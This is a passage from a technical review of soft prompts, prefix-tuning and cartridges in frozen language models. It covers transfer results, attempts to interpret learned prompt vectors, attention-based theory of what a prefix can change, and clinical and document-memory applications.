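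Lester and colleagues point out that the gains were larger on domains further from SQuAD, and that DROP, where full fine-tuning did better, comes from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does. DuoRC fits this pattern less well, because full fine-tuning also did better there even though film plots are fairly different from ordinary encyclopedia articles.

They also trained models to recognise paraphrases. After training on pairs of questions from the website Quora, prompt tuning reached 76.3% accuracy and an F1 of 84.3 on pairs of news sentences, compared with 73.1% and 81.2 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had apparently transferred very little, because about 68% of the news pairs in the validation set are paraphrases and a program that always answered "yes" would also get an F1 of 81.2. When the models were trained on news and tested on Quora, prompt tuning was half a point better on accuracy and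 1.2 points worse on F1.

### Does freezing the model prevent overfitting?

Lester and colleagues explain these results by overfitting. Full fine-tuning can change how the model processes language, so it can memorise particular words and accidental patterns that predict the answer in SQuAD. A soft prompt leaves that processing unchanged and has too few parameters to memorise much. The near-identical SQuAD scores fit this account, because the two methods differed only on unfamiliar text. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of freezing the weights from the effect of training fewer parameters.

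Adapters, prefix-tuning and LoRA also freeze the model's weights but did not show the same advantage, which is strong evidence that freezing alone does not explain it. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other datasets, including all six in the table. They fitted a trend line to the fully fine-tuned models, because models that do better on SQuAD usually do better on other datasets too, and checked whether other methods scored above it. None of the three did. The result is weaker evidence against prompt tuning itself, which they did not test and which trains far fewer parameters than those methods usually do.

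Models given only instructions or examples in their input, with no training on SQuAD, scored above the line. Fine-tuned GPT models moved closer to it as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024, so the amount of training on the task also seems to matter.

Vu and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the original prompt-tuning paper, tested a more extreme shift between training and test data. They trained mT5 to summarise English articles, then gave it articles in other languages to summarise in the language of each article. On Thai, the largest model scored 37.4 with prompt tuning and 30.1 with full fine-tuning, on a version of ROUGE adapted to languages without spaces. Given Russian articles, it wrote in Russian 84.4% of the time with prompt tuning and 57.5% with full fine-tuning.

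Prompt tuning still overfitted in Vu and colleagues' experiments, where training a prompt on English for longer put more English in the Russian and Thai summaries. Longer prompts had the same effect. Going from one vector to ten improved the Thai summaries overall, although more of the text came out in English, and going to 100 lowered their quality and put more of the text in the wrong language. The model's weights were frozen in all these runs, so freezing cannot be what prevents overfitting. The number of trained parameters and the length of training explain these results better. Zhang and colleagues also found that prompt tuning and LoRA transferred much better than full fine-tuning to related tasks without training examples, which fits either explanation.

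### The words nearest to a trained prompt

Lester and colleagues tried to interpret their prompts by listing, for each trained vector, the five vocabulary tokens whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. The five usually had related meanings. One group was "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another was "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors from the embedding space were not so closely related, so training had apparently produced vectors that resemble words.

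The words did not form an instruction when read in order. In long prompts, several vectors often had the same neighbours, which suggests that the prompt had more capacity than it needed. Lester and Constant later described soft prompts as "not immediately interpretable".

Some of the neighbours were class labels. A vector that started as the embedding of a label often still had that label among its neighbours after training, perhaps only because it had hardly moved. But labels also turned up near prompts that had started from random numbers, usually close to several vectors at once. Training must have moved those vectors towards the labels, which suggests that the prompt stores the list of permitted answers.

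The prompts learned for BoolQ come closest to showing domain knowledge. Their frequent neighbours included words such as "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about 20% of the dataset's questions are about nature or science. Lester and colleagues suggest that prompts may partly serve to prime the model to interpret input in a particular domain, but say this needs more investigation. If they are right, the prompt contains a readable hint about its subject but no facts about it.

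The make-up of BoolQ weakens the inference. In *BoolQ*, Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) sorted 200 of the questions by topic and put 22% under nature and science, but also 22% under entertainment media, such as films and music, and 11% under sports. If the neighbours reflected the topics of the questions, words about films should be as common as words about science, but Lester and colleagues mention only the science words. The word "science" may instead reflect the factual style of the Wikipedia paragraph that comes with every BoolQ question. Lester and colleagues also don't report how many science words appear near the prompts for other tasks, so these words could be common neighbours whatever the training data.

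The science theme could also come from the prompt's starting values. BoolQ has only two class labels, so in the standard set-up the other 98 vectors start as common vocabulary tokens, and some may still be closest to those tokens after training. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found this in a prompt for judging grammar, where every vector started from the same placeholder token and was still closest to it after training. Leftover starting words would explain a frequent science theme only if the starting words were disproportionately about science, which seems unlikely over many independent draws.

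Hambardzumyan and colleagues found no prompt vectors whose neighbouring tokens made sense for the task. Their answer vectors were easier to interpret. The one for "contradiction" was near "Unless", and the one for a negative film review was near "defective", but other answer vectors were near "470" or fragments of words.

Nearest words also leave out a vector's length, because the comparison uses only direction. Qin and Eisner note that a soft prompt can emphasise a word by making its vector longer. Several different prompts can also work for the same task. When Lester and colleagues trained five prompts for each SuperGLUE task and took a majority vote, the average score rose from 90.5 to 91.3. The prompts must have made somewhat different mistakes, so the words near one of them may not describe the others.

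One could test the priming idea directly by replacing the vectors near "science" with the embedding of the word itself, or removing them, and checking whether accuracy falls more on science questions than on questions about films. Lester and colleagues did not do this, and there is a strong reason not to assume the result. Later work described waywardness, in which a prompt solves one task while its nearest words form unrelated text.

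## What a learned prompt can and cannot change in a frozen model

The word nearest to a prompt vector indicates only the vector's location in embedding space. The vector's effect depends on how the frozen layers process it. For a single attention head, that effect follows directly from the attention formula and is quite limited.

### The effect on one attention head

Suppose two tokens of the text have weights of 3 and 1 before softmax divides by the total, so they get 0.75 and 0.25 of the attention. Adding a prefix position with a weight of 4 raises the total from 4 to 8. The two tokens now get 0.375 and 0.125, and the prefix gets 0.5. Each token's share has halved, but the ratio between them is still 3:1.

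This works the same way for any weights. If a is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, every other share shrinks by the factor 1 − a, and the output of the head becomes

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₚvₚ

Here vⱼ is the value at prefix position j, aⱼ is the attention that position gets, and the aⱼ sum to a. If the old output in the example was (2, 0) and the prefix value is (0, 6), the new output is (1, 3).

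In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) drew two conclusions from this. A prefix cannot change which tokens of the text a head attends to most, and a prefix with one position always moves the output towards the same vector, v₁, while the text affects only how far it moves. A longer prefix can move the output in more directions, up to one per position, but the prefixes they examined hardly did so. Attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. They suspect a conflict in training, because each prefix vector must both attract attention and supply the right direction.

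Full fine-tuning has neither limit. It can change the matrices that produce queries and keys, and so turn a ratio of 3:1 into 1:3.

The result about ratios assumes that the vectors entering the head are the same with and without the prefix, which is true only in the first layer. Petrov and colleagues confirmed the result there with a prefix for LLaMA. The result also applies to hard and soft prompts, since a prefix can reproduce the effect of either. It does not apply to a soft prompt placed after the text, because the vectors at the prompt's positions then depend on the text in the higher layers. They should also depend on the text when a soft prompt is used in T5's encoder, where the prompt positions attend to the text that follows them.

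### What changes over several layers

In the second layer, the ratios can change. Let xᵢ be the first layer's old output at position i, u the prefix value that the first layer mixes in, and aᵢ the share of attention that position i gives to the prefix. The second layer receives (1 − aᵢ)xᵢ + aᵢu. If H is the product of its query and key matrices, its score for position i attending to position j is, up to a constant factor,

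(1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) xᵢᵀHxⱼ + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) uᵀHxⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ xᵢᵀHu + aᵢaⱼ uᵀHu

The first term is the original score, scaled down. The second can raise the scores of some tokens relative to others. If it adds 1.8 to the score of the weaker token in the example, that token's weight relative to the other token's rises about sixfold, and the ratio goes from 3:1 to 1:2.

But none of the terms changes how the layer matches xᵢ with xⱼ, because that depends on H, which stays frozen here but can change in full fine-tuning. For example, a prefix might make every position attend more to names, but it could not make the head link each pronoun to the right name unless H already supported that.

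This calculation leaves out the feed-forward parts, which complicate the effects in a real model. For deeper models, Petrov and colleagues offer an argument and some experiments but no proof. They point out that a prefix interacts with each text position only through one number, the attention that position gives it, and that all mixing between text positions goes through frozen weights.

### Drawing out old skills and learning new ones

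Petrov and colleagues tested the theory on very small transformers whose training they controlled completely. The first had one layer and one head, and learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it sorted them in descending order with 85% accuracy, but with a one-position prefix instead, its accuracy on that task was 0%. The head had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and it still did so with the prefix.

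A second model had four heads and was trained on four tasks in equal proportion: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every digit, and adding two to every digit. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a prefix trained for one of the tasks, it did that task correctly 90% to 98% of the time. The attention outputs at the last input position formed a separate cluster for each task when prefixes were used, but were unrelated to the task the model was about to do when there was no prefix. Petrov and colleagues think that the attention layer works on all four answers in parallel, and that the vector added by the prefix makes the feed-forward part select one.

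A further experiment used a deeper model and two tasks it had not been trained on. A ten-position prefix reached 93% on sorting digits in ascending order and then adding one to each, which combines two skills the model already had. It reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, which requires counting. A transformer can learn this counting task, since LoRA reached 92% on it with the same number of trained parameters as a 12-position prefix, which scored 0%.

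The LoRA comparison rules out a simple shortage of parameters. It also complicates the explanation, because LoRA was applied only to the feed-forward parts and did not change the attention matrices. Evidently, a method can produce the attention patterns for a new task indirectly, by changing the vectors that reach the next layer. A prefix also changes those vectors, but in a much more restricted way.

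Petrov and colleagues suggest that when prefix-tuning cannot teach a model a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills involved. But they leave open how far their results from small models apply to large ones, which learn far more skills in pre-training. A task that seems new to a large model may only require a combination of skills it already has.

The 2023 paper predicted that a model could not translate into a language it had never seen, even with many translated sentences in its input. This prediction has not held up well. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), describes later work in which large commercial models came close to human performance at translating Kalamang when given parts of the language's only grammar book in the prompt. Other researchers found that the models learned mostly from the book's translated examples and made little use of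 its grammatical explanations. The thesis also softens the 2023 paper's claims, describing prefix-tuning as "potentially less expressive" than full fine-tuning, where the paper's first version had "strictly less expressive".

### Does the prefix compete with the input?

Wang and colleagues found that prefix-tuning did much worse than LoRA on LLaMA2 and Qwen2.5 models, and they looked for the cause in the attention patterns. They took one input from each of two datasets, removed the prefix positions from the final layer's attention map and rescaled the rest. The pattern over the text had clearly changed, so they concluded that fixed attention patterns cannot be why prefix-tuning does badly in deep models.

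Wang and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before and after adaptation, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical representations. LoRA left the similarity at 0.998, while prefixes of 16, 32 and 64 positions lowered it to 0.880, 0.824 and 0.796. The researchers treat the drop in similarity as a close approximation of the change in attention patterns. This is questionable, because a prefix changes an attention head's output even when the ratios between its attention weights on the text tokens stay the same.

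The changed maps are consistent with the 2023 theory, which allows changes after the first layer. They show that the claim "a prefix cannot change attention" is false for a whole model. But two attention maps cannot show whether a prefix can produce the particular pattern that a new task needs.

Wang and colleagues blame a trade-off instead. The shares (1 − a) and a add up to 1, so the prefix gains influence only at the expense of the text. The balance also depends on the length of the input. For a prefix of 32 positions, the share a would be:

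| Tokens in the input | All positions have equal weight | Each prefix position has 100 times the weight of a token |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 99.8% |
| 32 | 50% | 99.0% |
| 320 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 3,200 | 1.0% | 50% |

If all tokens had equal attention weights, the prefix would get almost none of the attention in a long document. Training can counter this by giving the prefix keys higher scores, and a score only 4.6 higher multiplies a key's weight relative to the others by about 100. But the same prefix then takes almost all the attention from an eight-token input. The table exaggerates the problem, because real attention is much less even and a head can weight the prefix differently for different queries. Gupta and colleagues' good results with prefixes on long worked solutions also suggest that dilution is not always serious.

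The remedy, PrefixMemory-Tuning, takes the prefix out of the softmax. Wang and colleagues first separate attention to the text from attention to the prefix, so that the two no longer share one total. They then approximate the match between a query q and a prefix key k by φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple fixed function. This lets them add up the keys and values of the whole prefix in advance, as a single matrix. Finally, they train that matrix, M, directly:

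new output = old output + φ(q)ᵀM

The original output keeps its full weight regardless of input length. The added vector still depends on the query, so it can differ from token to token.

With one training example per class, the new method beat LoRA by 8.1 points and ordinary prefix-tuning by 29.4 points, averaged over three datasets and two models. On questions about dates, LLaMA2-7B-Chat scored 71.2% with the new method, 67.4% with LoRA and 21.3% with ordinary prefix-tuning. Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 50,000 critiques of flawed solutions, after which it scored 62.5% on the math problems in Minerva-Math, compared with 23.9% with LoRA.

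These gains are large but weak evidence for the diagnosis, because the method changes two things at once. It ends the competition for attention, and it replaces the prefix with a matrix, M, that can add vectors in many more directions. Wang and colleagues measured this second effect and found that their method's added vectors were spread over many more directions than a prefix's. That fits Petrov and colleagues' explanation about as well as it fits Wang and colleagues' own. The method also makes interpretation harder, because M is a matrix inside the layer and there are no longer any prompt vectors whose nearest words one could look up.

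### A prompt as evidence about the task

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) studies the limits of prompting through what a model learned in pre-training, not through attention. A model trained on sequences from many different tasks has to infer the current task from the beginning of each sequence. The best way to do this is Bayesian inference, which starts with each task's frequency in the training data, raises the probability of the tasks that fit the sequence so far, and averages the tasks' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. A model that is trained well enough should behave this way. A prompt then works as made-up evidence that the model is facing a particular task.

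Genewein and colleagues tested this with coin flips, where they could calculate the ideal predictions exactly. They trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a new coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The ideal prediction for the probability that the next flip is heads is then (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), known as Laplace's rule.

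The model was first adapted to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six made-up flips cannot make it predict exactly 0.20, since one head and five tails give 2/8 = 0.25 and six tails give 0.125. Six flips are also too few to keep the prediction steady, as one more head would move 0.25 to 0.33. Holding it at 0.20 takes the equivalent of a very long record. After 19 heads in 98 flips, the prediction is exactly 0.20, and another head raises it only to 0.21.

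With a soft prompt of six vectors, the model predicted as well as if it had known the coin's bias, and only slightly worse beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. Genewein and colleagues tried every possible sequence of six real flips, and none did as well. The soft vectors don't correspond to any real flips, and they put the model into a state that six flips could not produce.

The second target was a mixture of two coins. Each sequence came from a coin with a 0.2 or a 0.8 probability of heads, with equal chance. The ideal predictor only has to find out which of the two it is. After a run of heads it is almost sure that it has the 0.8 coin, so its prediction approaches 0.8 and never passes it. The pre-trained model considers every coin possible, including ones that nearly always land heads, so its ideal prediction climbs towards 1:

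| Heads in a row | Ideal prediction for the two coins | Ideal prediction for coins of every bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.680 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.800 |
| 10 | just under 0.800 | 0.917 |
| 50 | just under 0.800 | 0.981 |

No sequence of flips can fix this, because the two-coin task needs a belief with two peaks. The model's belief about the coin starts out flat, and flips turn it into a single peak that narrows as they accumulate. For example, three heads and three tails put the peak at 0.5, which is neither coin's bias. A single head after that prompt raises the predicted probability of heads only to 0.56, when it should be 0.68.

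In principle, this argument might not apply to soft prompts, since their vectors are not flips. In the experiment, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not reach the ideal, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the ideal.

How far this applies to language models depends on their pre-training. Genewein and colleagues show that a predictor can be prompted to any mixture if its training data included prefixes that specify, like a small program, which mixture comes next, though they call this construction artificial. A language model trained on many written instructions is arguably closer to it than the coin predictor is, because a person can write in the prompt that the coin is one of two possible coins.

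One result does not fit the view that a prompt acts as evidence. Genewein and colleagues also trained soft prompts for an untrained transformer with random weights. Its predictions of coin flips came close to the ideal for both the two-coin mixture and coins of every bias, although they got worse quickly after 50 flips. The model had no learned skill to draw out, so training the prompt must have supplied it. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues used soft prompts to get facts out of a BERT with random parameters. An untrained LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence step by step without attention, hardly responded to soft prompts, which suggests that they work on untrained transformers because of attention.

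### How a prompt can be a universal approximator

In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved that some transformers with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function to any precision, given the right prefix. This seems to contradict their earlier paper. A single attention head is enough for a function of one vector, but for functions of whole sequences, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to sequence length.

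The formula for one head shows how both results can be true. If nearly all the attention goes to the prefix, a is close to 1 and the old output contributes almost nothing. The head then returns approximately a₁v₁ + … + aₚvₚ, where the shares depend on the query. Each prefix position can therefore work as an entry in a lookup table, with a key that marks a possible input and a value that holds the right output. An input attends mostly to the entries with the closest keys, and the head returns a weighted average of their values. The ratios of attention within the text no longer matter, because they affect only the old output.

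A table like this can require a very long prefix. With ten entries per dimension, a simple grid needs 1,000 prefix positions for three dimensions and ten billion for ten. Petrov and colleagues prove bounds on the necessary length, which increases with the precision required.

The proof also assumes transformer weights chosen for the purpose. Other weights can make prompting useless. For example, if a feed-forward layer erased all information about the input, no prefix could bring it back. Petrov notes that the proof also ignores rounding errors and the normalization steps in real models, which interfere with the way it scales vectors. He considers it an open question whether gradient descent ever produces suitable weights, and whether models trained on internet text have them.

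Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random weights, rather than specially chosen ones, approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness condition. Their prompts also make the layer average stored answers, weighting each by its closeness to the input. The approximation requires some combination of longer prompts, larger prompt vectors and a wider layer.

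In these constructions the prompt holds the knowledge, since its values contain the answers. The transformer architecture therefore allows a learned prompt to do more than trigger skills the model already has. Experiments with pre-trained models suggest that gradient descent usually finds a simpler solution, in which the prompt selects or combines those existing skills, and a short prompt has little capacity for anything else.

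There are also tasks that no prompt, however long, can solve in a shallow model. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for a given single layer, some datasets cannot be memorised with any prompt. The formula shows why this can happen. Take two texts of the same length that end in the same token, and a single first-layer head that produces its output at that token. The query is the same for both texts, so the prefix moves both outputs towards the same point. Suppose the task is to give each text the other's output. To move the first output to the second, the common point must lie at or beyond the second. To move the second output to the first, it must lie at or beyond the first, in the opposite direction. The point cannot be in both places, so no prefix can swap the outputs.

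### What hard prompts cannot reach

A hard prompt has the limits of a soft prompt and some of its own, one being that there are only finitely many hard prompts of a given length. Take a vocabulary of ten tokens and a model that answers each input token with one token. There are 10¹⁰ ways to assign an answer to every input, but a one-token hard prompt can select at most ten of them. Petrov and colleagues built a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of the 10¹⁰. They also found a difference in an ordinary model, LLaMA-7B. Prompting it with each of its 32,000 tokens alone produced 24,426 different continuations in total. Varying one soft vector produced 46,812 different ten-token continuations, and the search was not exhaustive.

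Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that this gap remains for longer prompts. For some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be prompted to give every possible set of answers, if the prompt's length is at most a fixed power of the length of the answers. Finding the best hard prompt is also NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, even for a task with one question and one answer. A search such as AutoPrompt's can still find good prompts, but it cannot rule out a much better one.

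A prompt's length also affects whether it works. According to Yu and colleagues, a prompt much shorter than the task will most likely fail if the model fails without it. With a prompt much longer than the task, the model will most likely give the same answer to every question that has the same length and the same last token. This second result resembles the trade-off Wang and colleagues describe, in which a long prefix leaves little attention for the input. Prompts whose length grows in proportion to the task avoid both problems, at least for some models and tasks. Yu and colleagues also show that the number of examples needed for a prompt to work on new questions grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

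These theorems matter for attempts to describe a soft prompt in words. If a soft prompt produces behaviour that no text of reasonable length can produce, even a correct description of it will fail to reproduce that behaviour when used as a hard prompt.

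## Learned prompts for medical text and document collections

Short prompts seem mostly to select skills that a pre-trained model already has, although a long enough prompt can in principle store answers itself. Specialised text is a good place to look for the difference, because hospital notes are full of abbreviations and half-sentences that are rare in general text, and an organisation's private files contain facts that no outside model has been trained on. A learned prompt that helps with such text may have added something the model lacked, or may only have steered it towards the right kind of answer.

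### Extracting information from hospital notes

In *Model Tuning or Prompt Tuning?*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared learned prompts with full fine-tuning on two tasks. In the first, the model marks drugs, their attributes and their harmful side effects in 505 discharge summaries, and links those that belong together. In the second, it does the same for social circumstances such as smoking and employment. Most of the notes come from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records.

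Peng and colleagues tested seven models: BERT and RoBERTa, each in a general version and a version pre-trained on MIMIC-III notes, and three sizes of GatorTron, which was pre-trained on more than 90 billion words, over 82 billion of them from clinical text. An earlier version of their system put a written question, such as "What drug is mentioned in the text?", before each note. They replaced the question with trained vectors in every layer, which this report calls a prefix, though they call it a soft prompt. Small classifiers on top of the model mark where each answer starts and ends.

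The F1 scores for finding drugs and side effects, counting only answers with exactly the right boundaries, were:

| Model | Full fine-tuning, no prompt | Full fine-tuning, written question | Full fine-tuning plus prefix | Frozen model plus prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.07 | 90.18 | 90.95 | 85.98 |
| GatorTron, 345 million parameters | 88.79 | 90.59 | 91.12 | 86.59 |
| GatorTron, 3.9 billion | 88.83 | 90.51 | 91.18 | 90.85 |
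| GatorTron, 8.9 billion | 88.91 | 90.63 | 91.15 | 90.93 |

Freezing lowered the smallest GatorTron's score by 4.5 points and the largest's by 0.2. Lester and colleagues saw the same pattern with T5 on general text. A frozen GatorTron with a prefix beat full fine-tuning without a prompt, but the prefix accounts for little of that gain, because a written question produces most of the same improvement. The question-answering format probably helps because it can handle overlapping or nested answers, which ordinary word-by-word labelling handles badly.

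The frozen models also did well with little data. With 100 training examples per category, the largest GatorTron scored 81.6 on finding social circumstances, compared with 85.9 with the full training set.

Comparing general and clinical models gives some indirect evidence about whether the prefix supplied medical knowledge. If a prefix could make up for missing clinical knowledge, a frozen general model should do about as well as a frozen clinical one. Across the seven comparisons that Peng and colleagues report, models pre-trained on MIMIC-III scored an average of 0.9 points higher than their general counterparts when both were frozen, and 0.3 points higher when both were fully fine-tuned. These differences are small and come without error bars, but they suggest that a frozen model with a prefix depends more on what it learned in pre-training than a fully fine-tuned model does.

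Peng and colleagues did not train the small classifiers on a frozen model without the prefix, so it is unclear how much the prefix contributes to the results in the last column of the table.

### From one hospital to another

Peng and colleagues also trained on MIMIC-III notes about social circumstances and tested on 518 notes from the University of Washington. The largest GatorTron scored:

| Method | Concepts, MIMIC-III | Concepts, Washington | Relations, MIMIC-III | Relations, Washington |
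|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, written question | 84.78 | 81.39 | 74.30 | 71.41 |
| Full fine-tuning plus prefix | 86.10 | 81.45 | 74.61 | 71.62 |
| Frozen model plus prefix | 85.88 | 82.99 | 74.32 | 72.80 |

The frozen model lost 2.9 points on concepts at the new hospital, and the fully fine-tuned model with the same kind of prefix lost 4.7. This is the same direction as the SQuAD results for T5, though the lead of about 1.5 points comes from a single pair of hospitals.

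The first two rows show that, with full fine-tuning, replacing the written question with a prefix gained 1.3 points on MIMIC-III notes and almost nothing on the Washington data. What the trained vectors added seems to have been specific to one hospital's notes. It could count as domain knowledge in a narrow sense, such as local abbreviations or phrasing, but it is not general medical knowledge.

### Newer comparisons with LoRA

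*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026) reports that LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning of Flan-T5-Large, with a ROUGE-1 score of 43.52 compared with 40.67, while training 4.7 million parameters instead of 783 million. A learned prompt that only matches full fine-tuning may therefore still score lower than LoRA.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models*, compared soft prompts directly with LoRA. Their models read part of a discharge summary and decide whether one event came before, after or at the same time as another. In "She was discharged on Coumadin", for example, the correct answer is that the Coumadin comes after the discharge. The soft prompts had 32 or 64 vectors, only at the input, and a small classifier on top chose the answer. The better F1 score from the two settings that He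 and colleagues tried for each of the lightweight methods was:

| Model | Soft prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, 345 million parameters (clinical) | 72.88 | 87.62 | 86.86 |
| GatorTron, 8.9 billion (clinical) | 71.65 | 87.33 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion (general) | 49.32 | 89.15 | not tested |
| MeLLaMA, 13 billion (medical) | 50.01 | 88.94 | not tested |

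The soft prompts did very badly, and with the two LLaMA models they failed almost completely. "Before" is the right answer for 15,113 of the 27,736 pairs in the test set, so a program that always answered "before" would score 54.5 on this measure, more than either LLaMA model with a soft prompt.

Peng and colleagues had brought the same 8.9-billion-parameter GatorTron to within a point of full fine-tuning without changing its weights. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but the prompts differ too. Peng and colleagues trained vectors in every layer, with 2.5% to 6% as many parameters as the model. He and colleagues' largest GatorTron prompt had about 0.003% as many. Li and Liang, and later Liu, Ji and colleagues, also found that vectors at the input alone performed much worse. He and colleagues acknowledge that longer prompts, better starting values or prefix-tuning might have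 changed their result.

They suggest that soft prompts worked better with GatorTron because its clinical pre-training suits the task. But MeLLaMA, which is LLaMA 2 trained further on 129 billion tokens of mostly medical data, did no better with a soft prompt than the general LLaMA 3.1. Architecture seems a more likely cause, because GatorTron's prompt positions can attend to the text, as in T5's encoder, while a prompt placed before the text in a LLaMA model cannot.

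With only one training example per answer, a 64-vector prompt for the largest GatorTron scored 56.3. This beat LoRA's best score of 41.4 but was only 1.8 points better than always answering "before".

He and colleagues then tested their trained models on 1,000 event pairs from published case reports. They left out the soft prompts, but the results may help explain why Peng and colleagues' frozen model transferred better to a new hospital. The smaller GatorTron's score fell from about 87 to 48.2 with full fine-tuning and to 61.0 with LoRA. As with GPT-2 on unseen topics, some of the frozen model's advantage may therefore come from preserving the weights, not from anything stored in a prefix. Awadalla and colleagues found no such advantage for LoRA in general question answering, so the effect may depend on the task.

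These studies test whether a model can find information in the note it is given. A prompt can improve that ability without containing any medical facts.

### Training a prefix to replace documents

Other researchers have trained prefixes specifically to store facts. When a language model reads a long document, it keeps the keys and values of every token so that later tokens can attend to them. This store, called the KV cache, takes up 84 gigabytes when LLaMA 70B reads 128,000 tokens. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues trained a much smaller set of keys and values to replace the document's own. The result, which they call a cartridge, is a prefix trained on a frozen model.

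The obvious way to train a cartridge is to have the model predict the document's text token by token with the cartridge in place. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this on a financial report by the chip maker AMD. The model could reproduce the report almost perfectly using 107 times less memory than the ordinary KV cache, but it was bad at answering other kinds of questions about the report.

They therefore had the model write its own training conversations:

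1. A program cuts a random chunk out of the documents, usually 512 to 4,096 tokens long.
2. The program picks one of five kinds of general instruction, which ask for a question, a summary, a reformatting of the information, a practical use or something creative. The instructions never mention the subject of the documents.
3. One copy of the model reads the chunk and the instruction and writes an opening message, such as a question about a patient's test result.
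4. A second copy reads the chunk and the message, but not the instruction, and writes an answer.
5. The program saves the conversation and repeats the process, producing tens of thousands of conversations.

During training, the frozen model processes each conversation in two ways. As the "teacher" it has the original chunk in its context. As the "student" it has only the cartridge. Gradient descent changes the cartridge, Z, to make the student's predictions match the teacher's at every token. With c for the chunk and x for the conversation, the training minimises the sum over all conversations and positions of

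KL( p(· | c, x₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ p_Z(· | x₍<ᵢ₎) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Suppose the next token is the year of an operation. The teacher, which has the chunk of the record in its context, gives 2016 a probability of 0.9 and 2017 a probability of 0.1. If the student gives each year 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The student can make this change only if the cartridge carries information about the year, because the chunk is no longer in the student's context.

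Matching whole distributions worked better than predicting only the tokens of the saved conversations. It raised accuracy on LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about patient records, from 47.6% to 51.3%. Varying the instructions raised accuracy there by about five points. The starting values had a larger effect. Cartridges that started as random vectors reached 29.9%, compared with 51.3% for those that started from the keys and values of unrelated real text and 55.3% for those that started from the beginning of the records.

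### Memory, accuracy and combination

For LongHealth, Eyuboglu and colleagues used the records of ten fictional patients, totaling about 100,000 tokens. A cartridge for a small LLaMA model matched the accuracy of the same model with the full records in its context, using up to 10 times less memory. For a collection of 16 scientific papers, the memory saving was up to 100 times, with performance measured by the probability of the correct answers instead of accuracy. Averaged over the tests, the cartridges used 38.6 times less memory and let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a follow-up on larger collections, reports that compression is usually 10 to 100 times.

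The third test was translation from Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web. Its grammar book is 484,000 tokens long in its source format, far more than the 128,000 LLaMA 8B can take in at once. Because the conversations come from short chunks, Eyuboglu and colleagues could train one cartridge on the whole book. The cartridge did as well as the model given a hand-selected 60,000-token version. It beat the model given only the first 130,000 tokens by 11 points on chrF, which scores a translation by the short character sequences it shares with a human one.

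Cartridges can also be combined without further training. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one for each of four companies' annual reports, placed them side by side in pairs, and asked questions that needed facts from both reports. The model gave the correct answers a higher probability with both cartridges than with only one. Using both also worked better than giving the model the reports themselves, but this comparison is weak because the two reports together were too long for the model and their ends were cut off. A second cartridge simply adds more keys and values for the model to attend to, though the two cartridges compete for the same attention weights.

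LoRA can also store documents, but it did so less well than cartridges at the same memory size. The best LongHealth accuracy was 55.6% with a cartridge and 47.3% with LoRA. At around one gigabyte, the model scored 54.3% with a cartridge and 45.3% with LoRA on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Eyuboglu and colleagues do not know why prefixes damage unrelated abilities so much less than LoRA does.

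Training a good cartridge for LLaMA 8B took about half an hour on eight H100 processors, far more compute than the model needs to read the documents, so the method is worthwhile only when people ask many questions about the same documents.

### Why cartridges are better evidence of stored facts

In the clinical studies, a high score could come from a skill that the frozen model already had. A model that can recognise drug names, for example, only needs to learn to mark them. LongHealth questions, by contrast, are about the records of fictional patients, such as which of five examinations a patient never had. General medical knowledge doesn't contain the answers, so when a model answers correctly without the records in its context, the information must come from the cartridge.

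The questions are an imperfect test. Guessing among five options gives 20%, and general medical knowledge may rule out a few. The companies' annual reports are public, so the model may have seen parts of them in pre-training, and a cartridge might work partly by helping it recall them. Kalamang avoids that problem, but in earlier experiments models learned it mostly from the grammar book's translated examples. The cartridge may therefore hold many word pairs and little grammar, which would still be added knowledge, though of a simpler kind.

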